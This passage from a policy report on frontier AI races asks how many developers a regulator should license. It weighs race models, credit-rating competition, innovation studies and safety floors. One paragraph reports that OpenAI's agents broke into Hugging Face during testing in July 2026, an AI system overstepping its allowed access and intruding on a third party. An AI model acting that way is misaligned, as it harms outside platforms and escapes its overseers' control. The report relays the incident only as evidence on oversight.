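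In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take larger risks. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with µ = 2 and e = 1.

| Teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

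Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that the teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's progress. AI developers can test their own models, so they already know their own progress, and a rule that also revealed their rivals' progress would move them from the third column to the fourth. That raises the risk by nine percentage points with two teams and by about one with four.

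Both results can reverse. With four teams, µ at 0.5 and e at 0.25, the risk is 77% if each team knows only its own capability and 61% if each knows everyone's. Going from two teams to four lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5% when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking, with µ at 10 and e at 1. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of four than the best of two.

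An enmity of 1 is probably too high for companies, since a licensee that comes second still has customers. Halving it lowers the risk for four fully informed teams from 61% to 39%. Owning shares in a rival should also reduce enmity. Google, for example, profits when Anthropic succeeds. Such shareholdings might therefore make a race less dangerous, although they can also make collusion easier.

### Close rivals and stragglers

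*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) explains why information about rivals can make a race either safer or more dangerous. In its model, states race to deploy a dangerous military technology. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that learn they are close have more reason to cut corners on safety. Races in the model are also usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. Frontier AI developers are close in capability, but no lead has yet decided the market, so the model does not clearly predict whether giving them more information about each other would reduce the danger.

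Other work suggests that the company in last place deserves the most attention. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a lagging state holds back a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and participants took more risks when they were behind. Licensing an extra company that could barely keep up might therefore add more danger than licensing one level with the leaders.

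### A model in which a cartel would be safer

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) studies the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable, while 5% always goes to safety research. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of every company.

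Slowing down lowers the risk because safety research has more time to catch up. Let V be the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. Each of N companies accepts the delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an earlier finish improves a company's odds of the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. N multiplies r because each company counts only one Nth of the danger it adds. The last term is what it expects to take from its rivals by finishing sooner. A rule that set one pace for all of them would need only V ≥ r, since the prize would go to one of them whatever the pace. With three companies, the threshold is 8.3% a month if they race and 0.25% under the common rule.

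| Companies | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5, racing | 95%, the maximum | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set κ so that three companies would choose 50%. The levels are therefore illustrative, and only the differences between rows are informative. The table also assumes that, at a given pace, total danger is the same however many companies there are. If each company adds its own danger, companies may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises from one company to five.

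In this model, a regulator gains no safety by issuing four licences instead of five. Issuing only two would reduce the risk, but two companies are also the most likely to collude, and the risk would still be about nine times as high as under a common rule.

Gan's common rule is the pace that maximises the companies' joint profit, so a perfect research cartel would choose the same pace. Collusion looks safe in the model because a catastrophe would ruin the companies themselves, and because the model omits the harm to customers of waiting years longer for better AI.

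Sharing discoveries would have the same effect as the common rule. If every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams learn how far their rivals have got but cannot copy them, so they still have a reason to race. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and that foreign rivals would read what they do publish.

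### What happened when a third rating agency grew

The credit rating industry offers evidence on whether an extra competitor lowers standards in an oligopoly. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and American financial rules long relied on grades from government-recognised agencies. Two of these, Moody's and S&P, dominated the business until a third, Fitch, gained a substantial share.

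Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that the two older agencies gave higher ratings as Fitch grew. The ratings also became less closely matched to the interest rates that investors demanded and worse at predicting which borrowers would default. This suggests that standards had fallen, rather than that borrowers had become safer.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, doubted that competition from Fitch affected the level of ratings, because the industries where Fitch did well may have differed in other ways. After accounting for such differences, they found no link between Fitch's market share and ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that, from 2000 to 2016, Moody's and S&P rated government bonds higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a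 fourth agency, DBRS, did. The effect of an extra competitor on standards can therefore vary even within one industry.

Competition can lower credit rating standards because the borrower pays for the rating and wants a high one, while the investors who rely on it pay nothing. Some AI customers resemble the borrower. A company that wants a model to refuse fewer requests may choose the least strict developer, and other people bear part of the risk. A hospital that buys a model for its own doctors has more reason to want a strict one.

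The closest parallel is competition among the auditors that AI developers agreed to hire under the White House accord. If developers can choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors may compete by being lenient. A licensing authority could prevent this by assigning the auditors itself.

### Whether competition speeds up innovation

The race models assume that closer competition makes companies work faster. Aghion, Bloom and three co-authors tested a related idea in *Competition and Innovation* (2005), using the patents and profit margins of British companies from 1973 to 1994. They found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an inverted U. More competition gives companies at the same technological level a stronger incentive to innovate to get ahead of each other. But when one company is far ahead, more competition reduces what a follower would earn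 by catching up, so the follower tries less.

Later studies have cast doubt on the shape. Correa (2012) re-examined the same data and found that innovation rose with competition until the early 1980s but had no clear relation to it afterwards. Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relation among American manufacturers, and suggested that the British result differed because British companies were closer to one another technologically. A regulator therefore cannot use the result to find an ideal number of licences, especially as competition was measured by profit margins and not by the number of firms.

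The explanation may be more reliable than the curve. Frontier developers overtake one another every few weeks, so they resemble the level industries in which competition speeds up innovation. Faster innovation benefits customers, but if safety research cannot keep up, it is also the danger that Armstrong and colleagues and Gan warn about.

### The case that rivalry makes AI safer

Safeguards that customers can see win business, which the race models leave out because they treat safety purely as a cost. Suppose licensees compete for the same $24 million a month as in the earlier research example, but customers now divide according to how much each company spends on safeguards. With n competing companies, each spends $24 million × (n − 1)/n², which is $6 million with two companies, $4.5 million with four and $3.8 million with five. If they colluded, each could cut its spending to what its licence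 required and keep the same customers.

Competition therefore produces more safety than collusion at any of these numbers of companies, although each company spends less on safety as rivals join because it has less profit to win. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds both effects among companies that build products on one provider's AI. Competing companies generally invest more in safety than they would if they maximised joint profit, but competition also reduces the profits that pay for this investment.

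This model and Gan's concern different risks, although their conclusions seem to conflict. Companies compete to prevent failures that their own customers would notice, such as bad medical advice, and would put less effort into this if they formed a cartel. Customers gain little by switching away from a company that might cause a global catastrophe, because the catastrophe would reach them anyway. A cartel might take more care to prevent one because it would consider the losses of all its members. But colluding companies can take less care when most of the harm falls on outsiders, as when German carmakers agreed not to clean exhaust beyond what the law required.

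Independent companies can also expose one another's failures. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing, and had already told the police, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face was a victim and would probably not have held a frontier licence, so the case is better evidence for having capable outsiders than for having more licensees. A competing licensee would also have a commercial reason to publicise a rival's failure, unless its own models had the same flaw, though colluding licensees might prefer to stay silent.

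The European Union's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, argued in September 2026 that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In a speech in New York that month, she said that ordinary enforcement of competition law sometimes comes too late in digital markets, which therefore need rules set in advance, according to an extract published by the European Commission.

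Her argument is convincing for failures that customers can see and trace to a company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is delayed, widely spread or hard to trace. Licensing more companies would not give them more reason to prevent such harm.

### What a safety floor can settle

A binding safety floor is a legal minimum that every licensee must meet. An alternative is to punish companies after harm occurs, which Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks existing law can do. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026) replies that if punishment after the fact worked well enough, it would be hard to explain why so many organisations set building codes and electrical standards in advance. This argument is stronger for a catastrophe, since no company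 could pay for the damage.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a legal floor on safety can remove most of the danger from extra rivals. With µ at 2, e at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, ten teams would run an 80% risk of disaster. With a floor of 0.9, the risk would be 10%, whether there were three teams or ten. A floor also protects cautious companies from losing ground to less careful rivals. Fortune reports experts' view that this threat keeps any company from credibly slowing down alone.

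But requiring a minimum safety effort does not guarantee safety. In Gan's model, when three racing companies must each spend 25% of their computing on safety instead of 5%, they put all the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set the pace. The White House accord sets no limit on speed either, so Gan expects that its audits will not slow the race.

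A minimum standard for safety results would work better. If a company could not continue until its model passed a safety test, skipping precautions would no longer get it to market sooner. The company would have to pass the test before further training and internal use as well as before release, because Gan's model includes danger from all three. Regulators would also need a test that measures the danger reliably, and current methods for evaluating models are imperfect. The research on government bonds gives some support for strict supervision, since pressure from regulators weakened rating agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

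The number of firms matters even if a safety floor is perfectly enforced. Licensees can still collude on price or all settle at the minimum. The floor also applies to each company separately, while the public bears the combined risk. If each licensee had an independent 2% chance of a catastrophic accident in a year, the chance of at least one would be 4% with two licensees, 8% with four and 11% with six. To keep the total risk roughly unchanged when going from two licences to four, a regulator would have to halve the risk it allowed each company.
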